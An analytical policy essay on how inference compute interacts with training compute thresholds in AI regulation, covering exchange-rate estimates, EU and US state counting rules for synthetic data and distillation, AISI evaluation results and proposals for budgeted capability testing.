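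These curves join the scores of different models, so a decline in the highest band may mean only that the models that generate the most text are not the best ones. A particular model might still improve if its user gave it more tokens.

To estimate the exchange rate, Ruiloba Portilla also grouped the models by training compute, in bands half an order of magnitude wide. Groups with more training compute scored higher at any number of tokens. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the benchmark run, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. He reports this as an exchange rate of 1.4, which agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson. On the long-document test, models with roughly a tenth of the training compute needed about ten times as many tokens for the same score.

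OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company released them together and the larger one had about nine times as much training compute. Both can run at low or high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder benchmarks.

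Each of these gains comes from one measurement at low effort and one at high effort, so a ratio such as 5.15 is very uncertain. The pattern also conflicts with Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that inference replaces training most effectively on harder and longer tasks. If larger models benefit more from extra tokens on hard tasks, it will be harder for a small model to catch up on those tasks by reasoning for longer.

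Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that dividing the runs by training compute, tokens and release date leaves few data points. The benchmarks favour science and questions with checkable answers, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. He also leaves out repeated sampling, where extra inference may help most.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) accounts for repeated sampling by counting training and inference compute in one budget. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and k attempts, the total is 6ND + 2Nk. It recommends small models trained on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. These models save compute on each attempt rather than in training.

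### Correcting the 1.4 figure

Ruiloba Portilla's token counts give a rate of about 1.2, not 1.4. Dividing 1.6 million by 111,300 gives 14.4, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude. A rate of 1.4 would mean a factor of 25, or 2.8 million tokens, and rounding cannot explain a difference that large.

The units also differ. Villalobos and Atkinson's rate refers to computation, while Ruiloba Portilla counts tokens, and a token from a smaller model takes less computation. He notes that token counts lose precision across different architectures but does not adjust for this. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the computation for a single pass through a model is usually close to the square root of its training compute. The Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the same relationship, because training a model with N parameters then takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² of compute, so N rises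 with the square root of training compute. Under this assumption, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about 3.2 times fewer parameters, so 14.4 times as many tokens require only 4.5 times as much computation.

The gpt-oss models show that the assumption can fail. The larger model used nine times as much training compute as the smaller one, so under the assumption it should need three times as much compute per token. It has 5.1 billion active parameters and the smaller model has 3.6 billion, so it needs only about 1.4 times as much.

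| Assumed saving per token in the smaller model | Extra inference compute for a tenfold saving in training | Exchange rate (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None (tokens only) | 14.4 times | 1.2 |
| 1.4 times cheaper, as with gpt-oss | About 10 times | 1.0 |
| 3.2 times cheaper, by the square-root rule | 4.5 times | 0.7 |
| Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate | 25 times | 1.4 |

The corrected figures are at or below the lower end of Villalobos and Atkinson's range for most language tasks, so on this benchmark, replacing training compute took less inference compute than Ruiloba Portilla reports. The difference grows quickly as the gap in training compute widens. Ruiloba Portilla discusses Ord's worry that extra inference could make a model trained on 10^24 FLOP as capable as one trained on 10^27. If each order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute to replace, that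 would require about 16,000 times as much inference compute. If each takes a factor of 4.5, it would require about 94 times as much, which many users could afford.

Ruiloba Portilla's broader conclusion, that training compute still limits what a model can do, therefore has to rely on diminishing returns instead of the exchange rate. If gains stop after one or two orders of magnitude, no amount of extra inference compute can make the smaller model match the larger one. Even the corrected rate comes from one score on one benchmark. The 10^25 FLOP models that answered briefly may also have had older or weaker training in reasoning than the 10^24 FLOP models that answered at length. If so, better training methods account for part of the apparent exchange.

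### Larger budgets at the frontier

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how individual models perform as their token budgets rise. Its paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the budgets that evaluators commonly use with much larger ones. The table shows the average gains for six models on five benchmarks, and the last column adjusts for the size of each budget increase.

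| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
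| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath result covers only 12 problems, but the contrast between mathematics and medical advice is still large. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they did not.

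AISI found some of the strongest effects in cybersecurity, where an agent can test whether an attack works. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, found that about 8 per cent of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The cost of further gains therefore grows exponentially, but it starts low. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Older models stopped improving at smaller budgets.

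AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect by how long a task takes a skilled person. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models completed 80 per cent of cyber tasks that take about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they completed the same share of tasks that take about 14 hours, so a twentyfold increase in tokens raised the task length about sevenfold.

These results show how much extra inference improves a given model, but not how much training it replaces, because the developers of most of these models do not publish their training compute. Comparing model generations suggests that extra inference can make up for an older model only to a limited extent. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, AISI gave successive models 10 million tokens each. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising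 the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by at most 59 per cent. The newer model benefited from better methods as well as any additional training compute, so the comparison does not show how much inference would replace a given amount of training.

Yang and colleagues compared cheap models given extra inference with a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved from 46 correct answers to 52 when it made three attempts and chose between them. Opus answered 57 correctly and cost less, at $0.10 per problem against $0.18 for DeepSeek at peak prices. On the app-based tasks, the best result for any cheap model was 82 out of 160, against 148 for Opus. However, the largest budget in these tests was only four times that of a single answer, while Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates start at ten times.

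### The Erdős problems

Inference scaling suits mathematics research because software can check formal proofs and many failed attempts do no harm. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs.

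Five models each had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. The other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different software around the model. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000. The original test cost about $20,000, so about eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. The average cost per solved problem rose from about $10,000 to about $44,000.

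Almost all of that money went to failed attempts. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. The model solved one of the problems in all six of its attempts, but another 172 attempts were on problems that it never solved. Even a perfect checker can pick out a correct proof only if the model produces one. The extra attempts were also unsystematic, so they do not show how the number of solutions would grow with a larger budget for each problem.

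Writing proofs in a form the checker can verify adds to the cost. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another of Erdős's problems in an 18-page proof, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. Some of the failed attempts may therefore have failed because formal proofs are hard to write, rather than because the mathematics was too hard.

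Other solutions soon followed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI had noted in September that AI companies disclose little about how they obtain such results, including how much inference compute they use. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of a company's success comes from a better model and how much from more attempts.

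## Where training ends and inference begins

Developers now run models to produce training material as a regular part of training. For example, when a model finds a correct proof after a hundred attempts, its developer can use the proof to train the next model. The computation is the same as when a model answers a customer, and only the use of the output differs. A law that counts training compute but not inference compute therefore needs a rule for whether to count the compute a model uses to generate text during its own training or for training another model.

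### Inference inside training

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem before the training program adjusts its weights. Writing an attempt is inference and takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, while training on it takes 6. If a developer generates 100 attempts of equal length and trains on the best ten, writing takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60, so inference makes up 77 per cent of the total. Inference takes the larger share whenever the developer trains on less than a third of what the model writes.

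Search during training raises inference's share of compute further. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP of search, and training the network on that move took about 10^11 FLOP, so inference accounted for 99.8 per cent of the compute.

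Few language model developers publish such a breakdown. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of R1's compute for post-training, and say they would not have expected this a year earlier.

Models also generate synthetic data, which is text for later training, and help train smaller models through distillation. The gains can be large relative to the compute used. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent as much compute as its original training.

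### One batch of text

Suppose the hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters writes 100 million answers of 10,000 tokens each. Generating these trillion tokens takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2 per cent of the EU's threshold. Whether this compute counts toward the threshold, and for which model, depends on what happens to the answers.

| Use of the batch | European Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues' test | California and New York |
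|---|---|---|---|
| Sold to customers as answers | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Attempts in reinforcement learning on the same model | Counts, including discarded attempts | Counts | Counts as reinforcement learning, with no explicit rule on discarded attempts |
| Private text for training another model | Counts toward the other model | Does not count if other developers could reuse the text | No explicit rule |
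| Published text that another model later trains on | Does not count | Does not count | No explicit rule |

The use of a model's output can also change after it is generated. A developer may sell an answer today and train on the stored conversation next year, or a customer may train its own model on the answers it bought. In the second case, the EU's rule for private synthetic data would count the compute used to generate those answers toward the customer's model, although the customer may not know how large the seller's model is. A meter on the chips could record the amount of computation, but not how the output would later be used.

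### What the EU counts

Under the European Commission's 18 July 2025 guidelines, providers should as a general rule count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including compute used for output they discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the ten.

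Providers may leave out several kinds of computation:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public text
- testing a model without improving it
- research that helps only through what the staff learn, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- training the teacher models used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts

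This broad count applies to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts toward the lower threshold of 10^23, which is used to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, close enough to 10^25 that these rules determine whether the model reaches the threshold. Generating about 3 trillion tokens for its own training would be enough to reach it, or about 760 billion if DeepSeek also trained the model on all of them. If post-training used the same share of compute as estimated for R1, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

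How much compute a provider must count also depends on how it combines specialist models, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro. Under the guidelines, a provider must count the compute that trained the specialists if it merges their weights, but not if it uses them as teachers, even if the final model is equally capable.

Later training by the same provider adds to the model's compute total. Recital 111 refers to activities before deployment, but the European Commission treats further development by the provider as part of the same model's life, even after release. Providers below the threshold must keep monitoring their totals throughout, because another round of reinforcement learning could push a released model over the threshold. Different rules apply when another company modifies the model.

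### A narrower test

Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, but the recommendations are their own. They propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games meet the second criterion because they suited the program at one stage of its development and would have been much less useful for training a different one. Ordinary synthetic text meets neither criterion, since any developer could reuse it. They acknowledge that this conflicts with Recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

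The study applies the test to Tülu 405B, a model that the Allen Institute for AI trained to give answers people prefer. Several models wrote answers to a set of prompts, and another model graded them. The developers then paired good answers with bad ones. Erben and colleagues would not count any of these steps, because their results are reusable. Next, an earlier version of the model calculated how likely it was to produce each answer. Erben and colleagues would count this step, because those probabilities are useful only for training this model. This step and the training itself took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the original training compute. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

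Reusability is harder to apply to distillation. The study counts a teacher's work when it supplies soft labels (its probabilities for the possible next tokens) because other training runs could not easily reuse them. But if the teacher labels a fixed collection of text, the developer can store the labels and train several students on them, so by the study's reasoning they resemble reusable text.

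The two approaches differ most when a developer uses a lot of compute to improve the quality of its training text. If the developer keeps only the best 1 per cent, the hypothetical model has to generate 100 trillion tokens to yield one trillion excellent ones, which takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's rule counts all of that compute toward the model trained on the selected text, and that compute alone is twice the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count none of it if the text was reusable.

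They would also let providers omit minor techniques from detailed tracking if these together used less than 20 per cent of training compute, unless the regulator asked for them. They reason that two standard ways of estimating training compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so small items fall within the margin of error. This is sensible for a model far from the threshold, but for V4-Pro the exemption is more than six times as large as its remaining gap to the threshold.

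### State law and distillation

Both state laws count a developer's later reinforcement learning, including the attempts the model generates during it. Neither has a rule for synthetic data or distillation, now that New York has dropped its distillation clause.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate limit for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos, writing about the federal order that has since lapsed, suggested a relative test, which would count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute. They chose this level because they found a statistically significant gain of about 2 per cent when fine-tuning used at least 14.4 per cent of that compute. Tülu's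 preference training used a far smaller share and still raised the model's score, so a relative test would also miss some useful improvements.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for distillation to cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. A student model trained on 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as if it had used 2 × 10^25. This would close most of the gap the EU leaves by not counting the teacher's training, but a single multiplier would treat a model that made light use of another model's answers the same as one that fully copied its abilities.

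### Can developers isolate the compute?

Microsoft Deutschland GmbH told the German government that the EU's rule on synthetic data was unworkable. Its paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, argues that a whole synthetic dataset seldom ends up in the final training mixture, and that developers cannot isolate the compute behind the portions that do. The German parliament's lobby register attributes the paper to Microsoft in its entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026). Microsoft sent the paper to the economics ministry on 23 June 2025. The final guidelines, published less than four weeks later, kept the rule.

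The objection is weak for data that a developer generates itself. The guidelines count discarded output, so the developer doesn't have to trace which portions it kept. It needs only the number of tokens generated and the size of the model that generated them. The European Commission also accepts estimates within 30 per cent. If synthetic data accounts for 5 per cent of a model's compute and the developer underestimates that part by half, the total is wrong by only 2.5 per cent. Microsoft's paper itself calls training compute "readily trackable" when defending it against alternatives based on the amount of data.

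The objection is stronger for text of unknown origin. Web pages now mix human and machine writing, and Erben and colleagues agree that an auditor would struggle to find the synthetic parts of a dataset or guess which model wrote them. The exemption for public data covers web pages, but not private datasets bought from a supplier or answers from a closed model whose size is secret. The guidelines are also awkward for a company that generates one dataset for five models, because they appear to add the full generation compute to each model. These problems call for rules on purchased and shared data, but they don't justify ignoring generation compute altogether.

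### Ord's second route

Ord's warning about training thresholds covers the capability that users can gain from a deployed model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he also considers what happens when a developer uses inference compute during training. A model that reasons for a long time, or makes many attempts, can produce better answers than it normally gives. The developer can train a new model of similar size to give those answers directly, then let the new model reason at length and repeat the process. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification.

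Ord's proof of concept is AlphaGo Zero. It began with a random network that estimated good moves and the chance of winning. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other, with search amplifying the network by looking many moves ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that search preferred and the results of the games, which made the next round of search stronger. After 36 hours the program surpassed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 4.9 million games. At 25,000 games per round, that is 196 rounds, though Ord gives 1,960 in a footnote.

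With search, the finished program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training had made the network highly skilled, but the program still needed computation during the game to play at a superhuman level.

Language models may not improve in the same way, because many of their tasks don't have a clear result like a Go game does. For essays, Ord suggests generating many drafts, editing them repeatedly and keeping the best, which depends on judging the drafts well. He also warns that progress might stop early, require ever larger models or take years of engineering.

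He expected such training to reach the EU's compute threshold but thought oversight would begin only at deployment, so a company could improve its models unseen. The guidelines partly address this concern, since they may require notification before training ends. The concern still applies to a model that a company never plans to place on the EU market.

The exemption for teachers creates another difficulty. Suppose a developer runs ten rounds of training that each take 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If it keeps updating one model, the rounds add 3 × 10^25 FLOP to that model's total. If it trains a fresh student in every round, each student's total might be only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, because its teacher's training is exempt. The European Commission defines a model broadly, partly because of distillation, so it could treat the whole chain as one model. But the exemption applies even when the teacher and the model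 concerned are the same.

### Smaller models and cheaper answers

The public evidence that developers are running such a loop is circumstantial. DeepSeek and OpenAI have disclosed single steps, in which one model helped to train another, but not long chains. Ruiloba Portilla therefore looks for conditions that would make a loop practical. One is that models have been shrinking relative to the Chinchilla optimum, by a factor of about 0.58 a year, and smaller models need less compute to generate training data. He counts only the active parameters of mixture-of-experts models, so part of the fall reflects the spread of that design, but active parameters are still the right count for estimating the compute needed to generate text.

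His other trend is the falling cost of a fixed level of performance. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a combined set of tests, he found the cheapest model available at each date that had reached that score. He calculated cost by multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens used. The median decline was 73-fold a year. An average weighted towards the more precisely fitted trends is 32,000-fold, because OpenAI's o1, an early and very expensive reasoning model, distorts the trend for one score. Without that score, the weighted average is 27-fold.

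A test run that cost $1,000 would cost $37 a year later at the lowest rate of price decline, $14 at the median and 3 cents at the highest. The median rate is close to two other estimates that Ruiloba Portilla cites, Epoch AI's median of 50-fold and a figure of 82-fold for the price per token. These rates describe prices, which also reflect cheaper chips and competition, so they do not measure a fall in FLOP.

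Both trends would exist without any loop, because small models and low prices also help companies serve customers. They also don't show that the new data would be good enough. A developer that wants to surpass its best model needs output from that model at its most capable, and the price of matching last year's performance is a poor guide to what that output costs. Small models may also be unable to learn everything a teacher model can do. Ruiloba Portilla cites research that found a critical size below which a model cannot learn rare and complex tasks, however much data it receives.

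## The argument for tracking inference compute, premise by premise

The argument for tracking the computation that users spend on a finished model has five premises:

1. A training compute threshold picks out the right models only while training compute tracks capability.
2. Extra inference compute raises the capability of a finished model.
3. A model below a threshold can therefore match one above it, at a cost that its user can bear.
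4. The law does not count this computation.
5. Tracking inference compute would close the gap better than other remedies would.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, makes every step of this argument except the last. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published the paper in October 2025 as a revised version of his February essay for Forethought. In the essay's abstract, Ord predicted that rapid growth in inference would "derail" governance by training compute thresholds, but in the GovAI abstract he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" such measures. He also added a passage explaining that governments need not abandon thresholds, because models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be ones that used a lot of compute.

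Ord mainly wants regulators to change how they test models, though he also suggests a lower training threshold for models trained to reason at length. Support for the claim that governments should track inference itself must come from other sources.

### How closely must training compute track capability?

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that training compute is not a sound measure of risk. Small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the average daily best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Hooker adds that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. A FLOP count also does not reflect safety training,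 so two models with the same count can pose very different risks.

The leaderboard comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it concerns parameters, and a small model trained on far more text may have used as much compute as a larger one. In a more direct example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o, scored 77 per cent at its highest reasoning effort. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although some of the gain came from longer reasoning during the test. By contrast, Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP to post-train Grok 4, and sees no significant improvement in performance from it. The same number of FLOP can evidently produce a large gain or almost none, depending on the kind of training.

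The first premise is too strong. A training compute threshold can work as a first filter even if compute and capability are only loosely related, provided that few dangerous models fall below it. Epoch AI still defends training compute for this purpose, partly because new capabilities will probably continue to appear in the models that use the most compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think this has already happened. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months of o1's release, and it probably used less than 10^26 FLOP. But OpenAI was a prominent company, and a regulator already examining its larger models would have known about the small one. Missing a comparable model from an unfamiliar developer would be more serious.

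Caputo (2025) suggests in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such developers may become more common. He uses "pretraining frontier" for the highest capability developers can reach by scaling up pre-training alone. If the leading companies get stuck there, chips will become cheaper and easier to obtain, and competitors will catch up. Many companies would then try different ways to go further, and the EU's AI Office could no longer rely on watching a few familiar companies. Caputo wrote in January 2025, when reports of disappointing training runs were new, and he presents this only as one possible future. In another, inference becomes the scarce resource, so the companies with the most chips keep their lead and regulators can still concentrate on them.

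Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with a moving one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that concern them, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. An efficient model with high test scores would rank near the top whatever its training compute. However, regulators would have to test many models before they could rank them. Developers also could not know before training whether their models would be examined, because that would depend on what competitors released. And the share of models examined would stay the same regardless of how many were dangerous.

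### What it costs to match a larger model

Extra inference clearly raises the capability of many models, as AISI's tests in mathematics and cybersecurity show. It is harder to establish how large the gains can get and how much compute they require. If replacing each order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute needs 10^2.8, or about 630, times as much inference to perform as well. The table compares this with the other estimates discussed earlier, which range from 4.5 to 100 times as much inference for each tenfold cut in training compute.

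| Exchange rate (s) | Extra inference for a tenfold cut in training | Extra inference for a hundredfold cut | Cost of matching a 1-cent answer after a hundredfold cut | Cost of matching a $10 attempt after a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 4.5 times | 20 times | $0.20 | $200 |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | $1 | $1,000 |
| 1.4 | 25 times | 630 times | $6.30 | $6,300 |
| 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times | $100 | $100,000 |

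The 1-cent answer is an invented example. The $10 price of an attempt is roughly what AISI paid on average for a cyber task with a limit of 50 million tokens. Both columns assume that price rises in proportion to computation.

A tenfold gap in training compute is cheap to close. The EU's and California's thresholds differ by that much, so a model trained on just under 10^25 FLOP might match one trained on 10^26 for 25 cents an answer instead of 1 cent. Matching a model trained on a hundred times as much compute is too expensive for everyday use, but many organisations could pay $6,300 for an answer that mattered to them. They might also have to wait, because if the larger model reasons for a minute, 630 times as much computation takes ten and a half hours at the same speed. Running attempts in parallel is faster, but the user then has to choose from hundreds of answers.

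These prices hold only if performance keeps improving over the whole range. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that extra computation can't close a hundredfold gap on most language tasks, can only just close it on step-by-step reasoning, and can close it on code and formal proof. Where it can't, a user who pays for 630 times as much computation still gets a worse answer.

In Ord's example, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained on 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times its training compute. His Forethought essay offers a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 of an order of magnitude of pre-training. By that rule, four orders of magnitude of inference are worth 2.8 of pre-training, which brings the model to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to his figure. The GovAI paper instead treats each tenfold increase in inference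 as equivalent to 3 to 10 times as much training compute, which compounds to between 81 and 10,000 times over four orders of magnitude. The model could then perform like one trained on anything from 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP, and at the lower end it would not match a model at California's threshold.

To show that developers can use so much inference, Ord cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The caption of his chart, however, gives the range as 1,000 times. The chart also combines several models, which is a bigger problem. In the version that Forethought published, o1-mini and o1-preview score between 8 and 13 per cent, o1 between 25 and 32, and o3 between 76 and 88. The largest jump, from 32 to 76 per cent, is between o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained differently. Within o3's range, extra inference added only about 12 points.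 The chart shows that o3 could put a very large amount of compute to use, but not that o1-mini could have caught up with the same amount.

Ord accepts that current techniques often reach plateaus that no amount of extra computation can overcome, but he replies that companies are quickly finding ways to use more inference before performance levels off. AISI's results partly support him, since older models stopped improving at smaller budgets than newer ones. The additional training that makes long reasoning productive can also take little compute, as o1 suggests, so a small model could have it too. But these advances only move the plateau, since extra tokens brought diminishing returns for models from every period in Ruiloba Portilla's data. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a 2024 lecture in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown compared the reasoning approach to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency.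 Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates are far lower for every type of task.

A highly efficient model needs less extra inference compute to match models trained above a regulatory threshold. Suppose a model trained on 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, already performs like others trained on 3 × 10^25. On tasks where extra inference can close a tenfold gap, it could match models trained on 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times California's threshold. However, the two gains do not always multiply. If the model reasoned at length on the benchmarks used to measure its efficiency, the efficiency ratio already includes some of the gain from inference, and multiplying by the full inference gain would count that part twice.

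### One excellent answer or many running copies

How much a user can afford to spend depends on the purpose. Some harms, such as mass fraud or a propaganda campaign, need many copies of a model working at once. A million fraudulent conversations cost $10,000 at 1 cent each but $6.3 million at $6.30 each, which would make most frauds unprofitable.

Ord describes the same constraint in terms of chip supply. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each task needs a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks. Alternatively, the copies could work a hundred times more slowly. Amodei put current systems at 10 to 100 times human speed, so they would then work at human speed at best. Ord thinks that heavy reliance on inference would somewhat reduce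 the danger from stolen or openly published weights, because anyone who obtained them would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for the inference on every task.

Other harms need only one excellent answer, such as an undiscovered flaw in widely used software or a missing step in making a biological weapon. A cost of $6,300 offers no protection against these harms. The GovAI paper adds that a thief who steals model weights and wants high performance on only a few tasks can get it from more models once extra inference improves their answers. The February essay did not make this point about stolen weights.

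Among these single-answer harms, extra inference probably helps hackers most. An agent can test whether an attack works, easily discard hundreds of failures, and reuse a successful one against many targets. Someone with 630 candidate recipes for a pathogen would need a laboratory to find out which worked, so the difficulty of checking may limit them well before the price of computation does. This is a guess, because the published exchange rates come mostly from games, code, mathematics and exam questions.

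The cost of a fixed level of performance is also falling, by 27- to 73-fold a year according to Ruiloba Portilla's estimate. If that rate continues, a result that costs $6,300 today will cost between $86 and $233 in a year. Much of the decline comes from the release of better models, so a user would get much of the saving by switching models. This makes little difference to the argument about thresholds, provided the better model is also below the threshold.

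### What the law already covers

The fourth premise is correct about the thresholds themselves, but European law takes some account of what inference can add. Ord points out that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models, requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risk. As a second safeguard, the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

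Both provisions are least useful for a highly efficient model from a little-known company. The requirement to allow for inference applies to models the law already classes as posing systemic risk, and designation depends on somebody noticing the model first. Caputo expects the 10^25 figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with few staff needs a definite threshold to decide where to look. California's law is even less flexible, and Ord concludes that regulators could not adopt a capability-based threshold under it.

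### Testing with a stated inference budget

A regulator could account for inference by testing what a model can do with a fixed amount of inference compute. For example, developers might have to report how often their model succeeds at each of several dangerous tasks when given $10,000 of compute per attempt. The test would capture any capability that appears within that budget, whether it came from a large training run, an efficient one, distillation or long reasoning. It would take place before release and wouldn't require anyone to monitor customers.

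Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and GovAI, suggest basing the budget on the resources and time a particular kind of user would have. A tester could set one budget for an individual and a larger one for a criminal group. Developers used to ask what a model was capable of, which becomes harder to answer as users find more ways to improve performance. Increasingly, they ask what somebody with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. Test results might also help predict performance at untested budgets, because Goemans and colleagues expect gains from inference to be easier to forecast than most other improvements. In AISI's cyber results, for example, each doubling of the budget added a similar number of points.

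Ball and Ramakrishnan object to laws that apply only once a model has shown dangerous properties. Under such a law, a developer that finds something alarming takes on new duties, so it has a reason not to look. Researchers also disagree about how to measure many of these properties, and a model may develop them during training, when testing is hardest. The incentive problem is a good reason not to let voluntary test results decide who falls under the law. It is a much weaker objection to compulsory tests for every model above a fairly low compute threshold, since developers could not escape their duties by declining to test.

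Cost is a bigger problem for small developers. A hundred tasks with ten attempts each, at $10,000 an attempt, would cost $10 million, more than the $5.6 million DeepSeek estimated for the full training of DeepSeek-V3. The regulator could start with small budgets and use larger ones only for models that did well, or it could pay for the tests itself. Caputo suggests that governments offer free automated evaluations, with a safety accreditation that developers could use to attract customers or lower their insurance costs.

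Even an expensive test can become out of date. Goemans and colleagues doubt that developers can anticipate every method users will discover, and they recommend repeating evaluations after release when new techniques appear. That works for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but once a model's weights are public, the developer can use a second test to warn people but cannot withdraw the model.

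Testing with a stated budget requires measuring inference compute, at least in the laboratory. The remaining dispute is whether governments also need to know how much inference people use after a model is released.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide who is covered by looking at the company. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The law's duties could then extend to everything the company does with AI, including its security and its internal use of models.

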